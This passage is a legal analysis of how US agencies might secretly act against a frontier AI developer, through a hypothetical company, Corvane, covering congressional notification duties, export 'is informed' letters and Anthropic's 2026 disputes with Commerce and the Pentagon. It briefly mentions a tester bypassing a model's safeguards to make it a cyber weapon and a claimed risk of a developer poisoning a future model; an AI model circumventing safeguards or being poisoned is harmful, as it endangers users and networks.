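The FRONTIER Act comes closest to dealing with covert operations. It would make its open procedure for emergency orders the only lawful way for any federal official, "including the President", to take action with the purpose or effect of limiting a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the wording covers any such action, not just orders, the National Security Agency would break the law if it secretly altered Corvane's weights for that reason, even if its lawyers thought an older statute allowed it. The disguised pressure case would also be illegal if the CIA had the same motive.

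*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, guesses that the drafters wanted to take back some control from the executive branch. It also notes that the clause does not cover how other agencies should coordinate with the Commerce Department in a crisis.

The prohibition has large gaps. It would not cover the copying of Corvane's weights in the secret entry case, because copying them would not limit what the company does with its model. It also applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for acting, so an agency could argue that it was only protecting an American company from foreign spies. Congress could close much of this gap by forbidding secret interference with a developer's systems for any reason, unless a named statute or a warrant allowed it.

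The reporting rules in the same bill might expose an operation by accident. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to their weights, within 72 hours according to the Canary Institute's commentary. If Corvane's engineers found traces of the National Security Agency's intrusion, the company might unknowingly report one part of the government to another. The Commerce Department could not investigate very far because, according to the commentary, the bill grants no power to demand documents or compel testimony. The bill also omits the AI whistleblower protections found in the Great American AI Act draft. Without them, an engineer who suspects a secret operation would risk their job by reporting it, and may have only a few odd logs as evidence.

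De Mooy writes that a narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it received a report of a serious incident. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill has been before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since June. Under the bill, Congress might learn that someone had tampered with Corvane's model, though not that the government had done it.

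Notice of emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would go to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers. The intelligence committees would not receive it, although they oversee the agencies most likely to attempt a secret entry.

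## Would Congress be told under other laws?

Two other sections of the US Code, 50 U.S.C. §§ 3091 and 3092, require the government to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities in general, and neither is limited to activity abroad. So even if the National Security Agency (NSA) needs no finding to enter Corvane's network, it may still have to tell Congress.

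Under 50 U.S.C. § 3091, the president must ensure that the congressional intelligence committees are told about intelligence activities, including any "significant anticipated" activity. The president must also ensure that they are promptly told about any illegal intelligence activity and any steps to correct it. Section 3092 places a similar duty on the director of national intelligence and the head of every agency "involved in intelligence activities". These officials must also give the committees any material the committees request, including the legal basis for an activity. The committees cannot veto these activities, just as they cannot veto covert action.

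The words "fully and currently informed" come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to a 1980 Senate report cited in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence* (Cumming 2006), they mean complete and timely notice, in as much detail as the committees may require. The Senate also expected agencies to volunteer the information. But § 3092 applies only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods or "other exceptionally sensitive matters", and the executive branch has relied heavily on that exception.

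### Is sabotage an intelligence activity?

Congress barely defined "intelligence activities," the term on which these duties depend. Section 3091(f) provides only that it includes covert actions and financial intelligence activities. Copying Corvane's weights probably counts as collecting intelligence, but altering them is harder to classify. In its 1991 report, the Senate committee described intelligence activities as gathering information and covert action as going beyond that. On this narrow view, neither duty would apply to altering the weights, because doing so gathers no information and does not aim to influence conditions abroad.

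A broader reading of "intelligence activities" fits the statutes better. Executive Order 12333 uses the term for everything the intelligence agencies have authority to do under the order. Sabotaging an American company could still qualify even if nobody has authority to do it, because § 3091 requires reports of illegal intelligence activities too.

A second argument that § 3091 would apply rests on counterintelligence. Section 3111 requires the FBI director to brief the committees every quarter on the bureau's counterintelligence work, and it describes § 3091 as already covering the country's "intelligence and counterintelligence activities". The NSA would probably describe its sabotage as counterintelligence to keep it outside the definition of covert action, but it would then have great difficulty denying that § 3091 applied.

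The 1976 resolution that created the Senate intelligence committee has a more detailed definition, which includes covert activities directed against people in the United States whose "political and related activities" an agency thinks may threaten internal security. The Senate wrote this soon after the investigation of COINTELPRO, and it evidently wanted to hear about domestic disruption. However, the resolution sets the committee's jurisdiction and does not bind the agencies. Selling a model that can break into networks is also not obviously a political activity.

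### Which agencies have to report

The NSA and the CIA belong to the intelligence community, the group of agencies that federal law designates for intelligence work. At the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, only the intelligence staff belong, which at Homeland Security means mainly the Office of Intelligence and Analysis. The Commerce Department is not part of the intelligence community.

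Section 3092 also reaches agencies outside that group, because it requires any agency "involved in intelligence activities" to report. The Commerce Department's export bureau would arguably meet this test if its agents helped the NSA get into the Tulsa data center. Just reading an NSA report and then sending Corvane a letter probably would not be enough, since that is ordinary regulation based on another agency's intelligence.

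An FBI operation could count as either an intelligence activity or law enforcement. Counterintelligence staff would be conducting an intelligence activity if they entered Corvane's network to watch a suspected spy. Agents with a criminal warrant for evidence of a hack would have a good argument that they were only enforcing the law. An administration that wanted to avoid telling the committees could therefore choose an agency, or an office within one, whose work would not count as an intelligence activity.

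Some other rules make it harder to keep such moves from Congress. The U.S. Code (§ 3313) requires each intelligence agency to give the congressional intelligence committees a yearly list of its agreements with other government bodies on significant operational activities or policy. An agreement between the NSA and the Commerce Department about AI developers could appear on that list, though possibly more than a year after the two signed it.

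Congress has also restricted special access programs, which are secret programs with unusually tight limits on who may know about them. The U.S. Code bars certain agencies outside the intelligence community and the Defense Department from starting one until 30 days after they notify the four party leaders in Congress. If the Commerce Department is one of those agencies, the rule could apply to a standing program of secret orders to AI developers. A single confidential letter would probably not count as a program.

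### How the duties compare with a finding

*Congressional Notification*, a directive that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence revised in 2017, explains what intelligence agencies are to report to the congressional intelligence committees. Significant activities include those that the president or the National Security Council specifically directs and those likely to have a major impact on national security interests. As a matter of policy, agencies should also report activities that they believe broke the law or that are likely to significantly affect the civil liberties or privacy of U.S. persons, a term that would include Corvane. If an agency is unsure, it should notify the committees. It is hard to see how the NSA could follow this directive without reporting the secret entry case.

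But the agency's head decides whether an activity is reportable, and the directive's usual deadline is 14 days after that decision. An agency head who takes two months to decide can still meet the deadline. This fits poorly with the statute's reference to "anticipated" activities, which suggests that the committees should learn of them beforehand.

| | Covert action finding | Notice under § 3092 | Notice of illegal activity under § 3091 |
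|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The president | The agency's head and the director of national intelligence | The president |
| Presidential signature | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Timing | Before the operation, with an exception for late notice | No fixed statutory deadline; usually 14 days after the agency decides to report | "Promptly" |
| Written form | Required, within 48 hours in an emergency | Required for significant anticipated activities and significant failures | Not specified |
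| Required detail | The president's determination, the agencies taking part and any use of third parties | A concise statement of the facts and their significance | The illegal activity and any corrective action |
| Effect on spending | No money until the finding exists | None stated | None stated |

The most important difference is that a § 3092 notice does not require the president's signature. The president has to sign a finding, and so accept responsibility, before the operation starts. An agency head may send a § 3092 notice after the weights have changed, and the notice need not show that the president knew.

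Section 3114 in the U.S. Code partly makes up for this. It gives the president seven days to send the committees any executive order, memorandum or policy directive that contains a direction to an intelligence agency. The House and Senate subcommittees on defense spending must also receive it. Unlike § 3092, this section has no exception for sensitive sources and methods. If the president signed a memorandum telling the NSA to enter Corvane's network, the committees should have it within a week. But neither an oral instruction from the president nor a memorandum from the national security adviser would trigger the duty.

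The committees should also learn about unusual legal theories, because each intelligence agency's general counsel must notify them in writing of a significant legal interpretation within 30 days after the agency starts an activity that relies on it. The NSA might defend its sabotage as a "protective" activity exempt from the federal hacking law. That theory is novel enough to require notice, but the general counsel who adopted it would decide whether it was significant.

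A presidential finding does not guarantee that Congress will be told either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains* describes a 2007 report in which the House intelligence committee said intelligence agencies had failed to tell Congress about a "significant" covert action. The agencies called the failure inadvertent.

### The surveillance program of 2001

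The nearest precedent for the secret entry case is a program that President George W. Bush authorized in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks. Without court orders, the NSA intercepted communications between the United States and other countries when it had reason to think one party was linked to al Qaeda. Like the entry into Corvane's network, the program was secret NSA work that reached into the United States.

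Only a few members of Congress heard about the program at first. On October 25, White House officials and the NSA's director briefed the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. The NSA gave 17 briefings before newspapers revealed the program in December 2005. Some of the lawmakers who attended said they could not discuss the program even with other members of their own committees.

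Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, argued in a letter to Bush that these limited briefings violated the National Security Act (Harman 2006). She had attended some of them as a member of the Gang of Eight. Two weeks later, in a memo dated January 18, 2006, Alfred Cumming of the Congressional Research Service reached a similar but more cautious conclusion.

Going by public descriptions, Cumming thought the program looked like intelligence collection, which the definition of covert action excludes. He pointed out that the 1991 act lets the president limit notice to the Gang of Eight only for covert actions. For everything else, the law requires notice to "the congressional intelligence committees". Briefing only the Gang of Eight therefore "would appear to be inconsistent with the law".

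Cumming also considered how the administration might respond. It could rely on the "due regard" clause, since the 1980 Senate report accepted that officials might, in extremely rare circumstances, hold back "certain sensitive aspects" of a program. He noted that this wording covers aspects of a program and does not expressly let officials conceal its existence. The administration could also say that committee leaders had accepted limited briefings for years, or that no law stopped them from telling their colleagues.

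The administration did make two of these arguments. The Justice Department wrote in its March 2006 *Responses to Questions from Chairman Sensenbrenner* that the "due regard" clause allowed more limited disclosure of exceptionally sensitive matters. It added that administrations of both parties had long briefed only the committees' leaders on such matters, and quoted Cumming's own memo on the leaders' acceptance of the practice.

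Peter Hoekstra, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, went further in a letter from the committee (2006), arguing that § 3092 does not require officials to brief each member. Section 3091 tells the president and the committees to establish reporting procedures, and Hoekstra said the briefings had followed those procedures. He added that chairs customarily receive many reports on behalf of their committees.

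The Federation of American Scientists answered that Hoekstra's reading would make the Gang of Eight provision redundant, because the president would never have had to tell the other members. The same objection weakens the administration's argument, because the covert action statute also contains the "due regard" clause, and Congress still thought it necessary to write a separate rule for limiting notice to eight people. Cumming's reading is better, although Hoekstra was right that the committees' leaders had gone along with the practice.

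No court settled the dispute. Officials agreed in February 2006 to brief both full committees, according to JURIST's *Top Democrat on House intelligence panel says White House blocked surveillance briefing* (2006). By late March, the Justice Department reported only that the administration had briefed a new Senate subcommittee and was making similar arrangements in the House. DeVine reports that officials still sometimes tell only the two committees' four leaders about a sensitive activity that is not a covert action. No statute or committee rule provides for such briefings.

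Small oral briefings also cause disputes about what officials disclosed. Bob Graham, who had chaired the Senate committee, said officials had not told him that the NSA would act without warrants. The Justice Department replied that the lack of warrants had been clear to everyone who attended. Members could not take notes, as Harman complained, so they had little to check their memories against.

The duty to report illegal activities did not help, because a Justice Department lawyer had concluded that the program was legal. His successors found serious flaws in that opinion, and several senior officials nearly resigned over the program in March 2004. The public and most members of the intelligence committees did not learn of the program for nearly two more years. Section 3091 works best when officials discover a subordinate's crime, but badly when the White House has approved the activity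 and its lawyers have defended it.

The program involved only interception, but officials spoke about secret searches in similar terms. When senators asked whether Bush had authorized physical searches without warrants, the Department of Justice would not say. Its *Answers to Questions for the Record Posed to Attorney General Alberto Gonzales* states that the government notifies Congress of classified intelligence activities by briefing the oversight committees and, "in certain circumstances, congressional leadership". Under that approach, the government would probably tell Congress about a secret entry, but perhaps only a few of its leaders.

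### Other ways Congress could find out

FISA requires regular reports to the judiciary committees as well as the intelligence committees. For section 702 collection, the U.S. Code's *Congressional Oversight* requires these reports to cover directives to companies, legal challenges to those directives and failures to comply. A directive to the operator of Corvane's data center should therefore appear in a report. That reporting requirement is in the part of FISA that expired in June 2026, but FISA's older parts have their own reporting rules for court-approved surveillance and searches. None of these reports would reveal an entry the NSA made without using FISA.

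The figures can also be wrong. The Department of Justice acknowledged in a letter to Congress that its inspector general had found errors in the department's recent reports on the FBI's national security letters. The errors came from poor tracking rather than concealment.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, offer a better chance of exposing a hidden operation. An intelligence employee can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The inspector general then sends the complaint to the agency's head or the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

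In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, missed that deadline for a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. The Justice Department had advised that the complaint did not concern an intelligence activity under the director's authority. But the inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, and they received it about three weeks after the deadline. An NSA officer who reported the sabotage of Corvane's model might face the same argument about what counts as an intelligence activity. The officer might also doubt that an inspector general was independent, since Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

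The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, is a much weaker safeguard. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left one member and no quorum. Even a full board might have no role in Corvane's case, because its oversight covers efforts to protect the country from terrorism, and the NSA is worried about a foreign spy service.

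### What Congress would hear about Corvane

In the secret entry case, the NSA should notify both intelligence committees in writing, and do so before the entry if it planned the operation in advance. This duty most clearly applies to copying the weights, but on the better reading it also applies to altering them. If the president ordered the entry in a signed memorandum, the committees should receive the memorandum within seven days. If the NSA had no warrant or other legal authority, the president should also promptly report the entry as illegal. The 2001 program suggests that, in practice, only four to eight members would receive an oral briefing, and the agency's lawyers would maintain that nothing illegal happened.

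Notice is less certain in the disguised pressure case. The CIA is plainly an intelligence agency, but persuading a bank to withdraw a loan gathers no information and would be hard to call counterintelligence. Both committees should still receive notice if the White House directed the campaign, because the 2017 directive treats significant activities of that kind as reportable. The best argument for prompt notice is that the campaign is illegal, because the National Security Act denies the CIA internal security functions. If the agency answered that its real aim was foreign, the campaign would probably need a finding and notice before it began.

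The secret order case would probably not require a report to the intelligence committees, because the Commerce Department is regulating Corvane, not spying on it, and §§ 3091 and 3092 do not cover ordinary regulation. If the NSA had asked for the letter as part of its own operation, its notice to the intelligence committees should describe the Commerce Department's role. An order under the supply chain statute would have separate notice rules. The committees that oversee export controls can request information from the department, but they would first need a reason to ask. Corvane's chief executive is best placed to give them one but is instructed by the letter to keep quiet.

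## Can a company contest an order the government keeps private?

In the secret order case, Corvane's chief executive at least knows which agency sent the letter. Whether Corvane can contest the order depends largely on which statute the agency used. Two disputes between Anthropic and the federal government tested this in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private export order that took two models offline worldwide. Anthropic has also been in court since March over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

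Neither move was a covert action. Anthropic knew who was acting against it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended both moves in public. The disputes are therefore useful evidence about secret orders, but weak evidence about secret entry or disguised pressure, where the company doesn't know the government is involved.

### The June export order

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the company's account. The letter required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models at the time, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

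Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export license for a named item or transaction. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that often precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model, and this letter covered foreign nationals everywhere rather than a few named customers.

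The public found out because Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. The government did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis, so for four days outside lawyers had to guess. Just Security correctly named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 but described a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and it showed that Commerce had cited other provisions.

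The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two of the order's legal bases. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, restricts exports for military intelligence purposes to users from countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. It was an odd basis for an order that also covered a student in France, and Commerce did not say which military intelligence uses it meant. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

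The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn it into a cyber weapon. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export law when the company refused. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It also said that the government had known about these vulnerabilities before Fable's release and that other public models had them too. Access to the two models returned on June 30, 18 days after the letter arrived.

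### Is access to a model an export?

Commerce can require an export license only for what the law treats as an export. Besides sending items abroad, this also includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which the "deemed export" rule treats as an export to that person's home country. The June letter relied on both kinds of export, covering "sending or taking" the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals.

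The rule fits model weights well, because if Anthropic gave a foreign engineer a copy of Fable's weights, it would be handing over the technology itself. But an ordinary customer only sends questions over the internet and gets answers back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. As Rozenshtein points out, a control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including people it needed to fix the flaw.

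Commerce's past statements make it harder to call that exchange a release. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to the technology. It has also treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines, as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend those rules to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Members probably thought the rules did not already cover such use, but a bill passed by one chamber is weak evidence of what existing law means.

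The government has two reasonable replies. First, a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. If enough answers can reproduce much of what the model does, access resembles a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of distillation. Second, as Rozenshtein suggests, some individual answers could count as controlled technology, such as instructions for building tools that attack computer networks.

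Both arguments fit poorly with the actual letter. Commerce imposed its license requirement on the two models by name, not on particular answers. The distillation argument also conflicts with how the deemed export rule treats object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The rule leaves object code out, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the original source code. Anthropic could also have invoked an exception for software already in wide circulation.

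Section 4817 gives Commerce some support because it lists telling a person that a license is required as one kind of interim control. But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment, and a letter to one company involves no public comment. An order limited to copies of the model's weights, or to accounts that a foreign army was using, would have been much easier to defend. On the arguments so far, a ban on all foreign access seems to go beyond what the export rules allow.

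### How much a judge could review

Having the better reading of the rules might not help a company much. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary, exceed the agency's authority or skip required steps. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export control functions from that review, so a company can't simply argue that Commerce ignored the evidence or failed to explain itself.

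It can still bring constitutional claims, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar them. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, brought such a claim after President Obama ordered it in 2012 to sell its interests in wind farms near Navy airspace in Oregon. The statute behind the order barred review of the president's decision, but in 2014 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Corvane could make the same demand, though it might receive very little if most of the file is classified.

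A company can also argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers. The Supreme Court allows that argument only in narrow circumstances, and in a 2025 case about nuclear waste it said that an ordinary misreading of a statute is not enough. So the best objection to the June order, that using a model is not exporting it, could fail even if a judge agreed with it.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued anyway. It filed in the federal district court in Washington on June 23, arguing that access to a model does not amount to a release. According to the Harvard Law Review, the company also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which sanctions law generally protects.

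Customers regained access to the models a week later, so the government could argue that the case was moot because a judge had no access left to restore. Legion could answer that Commerce might send another letter at any time, but the government could reply that a new letter would be based on new facts. A private order that lasts 18 days may well end before any court can rule on it.

Corvane could also apply for the license or try an appeal within the Commerce Department. Either would be quicker than a lawsuit, but the people deciding would work for the department that sent the letter.

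### The supply chain designations

Anthropic's other dispute began with a contract. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using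 the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal papers, dated March 3, relied on two statutes.

The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also notify committees of Congress, explain the risk and discuss the alternatives the department considered. The statute gives the supplier no right to advance notice of any of this.

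Section 3252 also allows much more secrecy than Hegseth used, and it comes closer to a secret order than any other procurement power discussed here. The secretary may withhold the reasons for an exclusion after finding that disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them would. The department then tells the affected parties only what they need to know to carry out the exclusion. As Lawfare explains, the statute also bars judicial review in such cases, although a court might still insist on hearing constitutional claims. If the department excluded Corvane this way, the company might learn only that a contractor no longer wanted its model.

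The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, gives companies more protection. An agency normally has to give a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but the notice stays confidential until the agency has decided. In an urgent case, the agency can act first and complete these steps later. An excluded company can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9. The case in the D.C. Circuit was under § 4713, and the case in a California district court covered § 3252 and the two social media posts.

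### The August ruling

On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. It held that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government said it had reacted to the contract terms Anthropic insisted on, not to anything the company said. The court found direct evidence to the contrary in the posts by Trump and Hegseth and in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael wrote that the company's risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

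A company fighting a private order would rarely have evidence like this, because officials who send a discreet letter don't usually post on social media about why they are angry. To prove retaliation, Corvane would first need a court to order the government to hand over its internal messages, and the government could resist by invoking the state secrets privilege.

The court also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. An agency that labels a domestic company a security risk must first disclose its unclassified reasons and let the company answer, unless it can show a real need for speed. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued, and part of that basis was wrong. Michael had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access its models once the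 Pentagon had deployed them. The government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. If the reasons had stayed secret, nobody who could correct the mistake would have seen it.

The government replied that § 3252 allows it to limit disclosure and that this satisfied due process. The court disagreed because following a statute does not excuse an agency from following the Constitution. The government also had not shown that it had sensitive information to protect, because it had filed the entire record publicly. But the court accepted that the Pentagon could often designate a supplier without prior notice, for example in a real emergency or when the supplier was a foreign company with no due process rights. An urgent secret designation of Corvane might therefore be upheld under the same analysis.

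The notices to Congress were defective too. Hegseth had sent committees six identical letters that did not discuss less intrusive measures. The government called such errors harmless, but the court answered that Congress's failure to ask for more information did not show what it would have done with a proper briefing. The department had also broken its own rule that the intelligence under secretary must assess the risk, because Michael assessed it himself while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

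This part of the ruling matters most for secret orders, because congressional committees may be the only outsiders who hear about one. Anthropic could point out the defects only because it had the letters. If the department had kept the letters confidential, a committee would have had to notice the missing discussion and object.

Defenders of the government think the court gave too little weight to the military's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees that national security should not end judicial review, but argues that the Pentagon faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses of it. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which the court said the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to call the current one a potential saboteur.

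### The D.C. Circuit's answer

Anthropic has done worse in the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war.

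On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the statute. The majority found that the exclusion stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its public statements, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). It also accepted that the department could exclude the company immediately on urgent national security grounds.

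The rulings conflict less on the statutes than they seem to. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, while § 4713 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so a court could find that only § 4713 applies to Anthropic. The courts' statements about the company's speech are much harder to reconcile, since the same officials took both actions in the same week for largely the same reasons.

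Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the D.C. Circuit panel relied on a dictionary for important parts of its reading of the statute, even though Congress's own words describe different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, criticizes the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors less sure what could make them a supply chain risk.

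On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed the California court's March 26 preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

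The evidence from these cases is mixed for Corvane. The California court blocked the government's actions less than a month after they began, so a company can get a quick and serious hearing against the Pentagon. But Anthropic had public posts, a published record and briefs from dozens of supporters, and it still lost in the only appeals court to have ruled on the merits.

### The Defense Production Act and invention secrecy

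Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders. The California court treated the threat as evidence against him because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Most of the act, including the power Hegseth threatened to use, lapses unless Congress renews it, so officials have to check that it is in force before relying on it.

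It is unclear whether Hegseth could have used the act to get what he wanted. Under the regulations, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms and that it did not sell a version of Claude without them. The government could have replied that a company should not be able to get around the act by writing restrictions into its contracts.

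The act is also poorly suited to stopping a model, because Congress designed it to make companies produce things. An official who wanted to slow Corvane might instead use the president's power to allocate materials and services, and send the chips it was waiting for to a defense project. The government can also use the act to demand information. In 2023 President Biden used it to order developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The act does not generally forbid a company from disclosing that it has received an order, though the details of a classified contract would have to stay secret.

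Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the commissioner for patents must withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret if a defense agency concludes that publishing it would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time. Violating an order is a crime, but an applicant can appeal it to the commerce secretary and seek compensation for losses.

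The Invention Secrecy Act would rarely help the government against an AI developer. The act mainly works through patent applications, and companies usually protect model weights and training methods by keeping them secret. If Corvane applied for a patent on a new training technique, a secrecy order could stop it from publishing or selling the technique. The order would not require Corvane to stop training or withdraw a model already on sale.

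Two cases from 1978 suggest that inventors can contest a secrecy order by protesting publicly. The government imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler that a group of inventors in Seattle built with their own money. Both sets of inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted the orders within months, without a court ruling. Publicity may have had a similar effect in June 2026, when a long shutdown threatened to damage confidence in the American AI industry, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

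### A voluntary review with unpublished rules

The government can also get much of what it wants without issuing an order. The prerelease review of new models under Executive Order 14409 is officially voluntary for developers.

It is harder to say how free that choice is. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check what developers agree to or may say about the results, or what happens if a review goes badly. If Sacks's account is right, the government also began with a request in Anthropic's case, then followed it with an export order ten days after promising that review would be voluntary. A company that gets a similar request now has good reason to take it as a warning.

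A judge would find it difficult to review a developer's agreement to delay a release, because courts normally need a government decision to examine and the developer has not received one. The developer would have to prove that officials coerced it. Even then, *Vullo* would help only if the officials were trying to suppress its views.

### Corvane's options

The table sets out what the target of each measure could expect.

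| Measure | Who decides | Written reasons | Notice to Congress | Is the target told? | May it speak? | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Commerce Department | A written notice, which may explain little | Not automatic; committees can ask | Yes | Yes, unless the contents are classified | Constitutional claims, and narrow claims that Commerce had no power to act |
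| § 3252 designation | Defense secretary | A written determination, which the secretary may withhold | Required before the exclusion | Only as far as needed, if the secretary limits disclosure | No general gag | Barred if the secretary limits disclosure, except perhaps for constitutional claims |
| § 4713 exclusion | Head of the agency | A written determination | Required, but can wait in an urgent case | Yes, normally 30 days ahead | Not about the notice until the agency decides | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
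| Defense Production Act order | President or an agency acting for the president | The order itself | None for each order | Yes | Yes, apart from classified details | Ordinary courts |
| Invention secrecy order | Commissioner for patents, at an agency's request | The order itself | None for each order | Yes | Not about the invention | Appeal to the commerce secretary; suits for compensation |
| Executive Order 14409 review | The developer, on paper | Framework unpublished | No published duty | Yes, if it takes part | Depends on unpublished terms | Very little, because there is no order |

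Corvane would first have to decide whether to obey the instruction to keep quiet. Export law gives Commerce no general power to silence a company that receives an "is informed" letter. Congress wrote gag rules for national security letters but no comparable rules for "is informed" letters. Nvidia, the chipmaker, told investors about such letters in 2022 and 2025, because public companies are expected under securities law to disclose important setbacks. If Commerce told Corvane to say nothing, it would be restraining speech in advance without a statute authorizing it, which courts very rarely accept.

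The instruction would be riskier to ignore if Commerce classified the letter. A chief executive who revealed its contents could lose any security clearance they held and might face prosecution. Corvane could still hire a lawyer with a clearance and ask a court to let it file under seal. But the company might hesitate to test whether the government had classified the letter properly.

The visibility of the order's effects also matters. Corvane could not withdraw a popular model without customers asking why, just as Anthropic could not hide a worldwide shutdown. An order to stop training an unreleased model, or to hand over its weights, could stay hidden for months because nobody outside the company would see a change. Export law is an especially poor basis for those orders, because neither training a model in Oklahoma nor giving its weights to the US government is an export. Officials would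 need some other authority, and a company that asked them to identify it might find that they had none.

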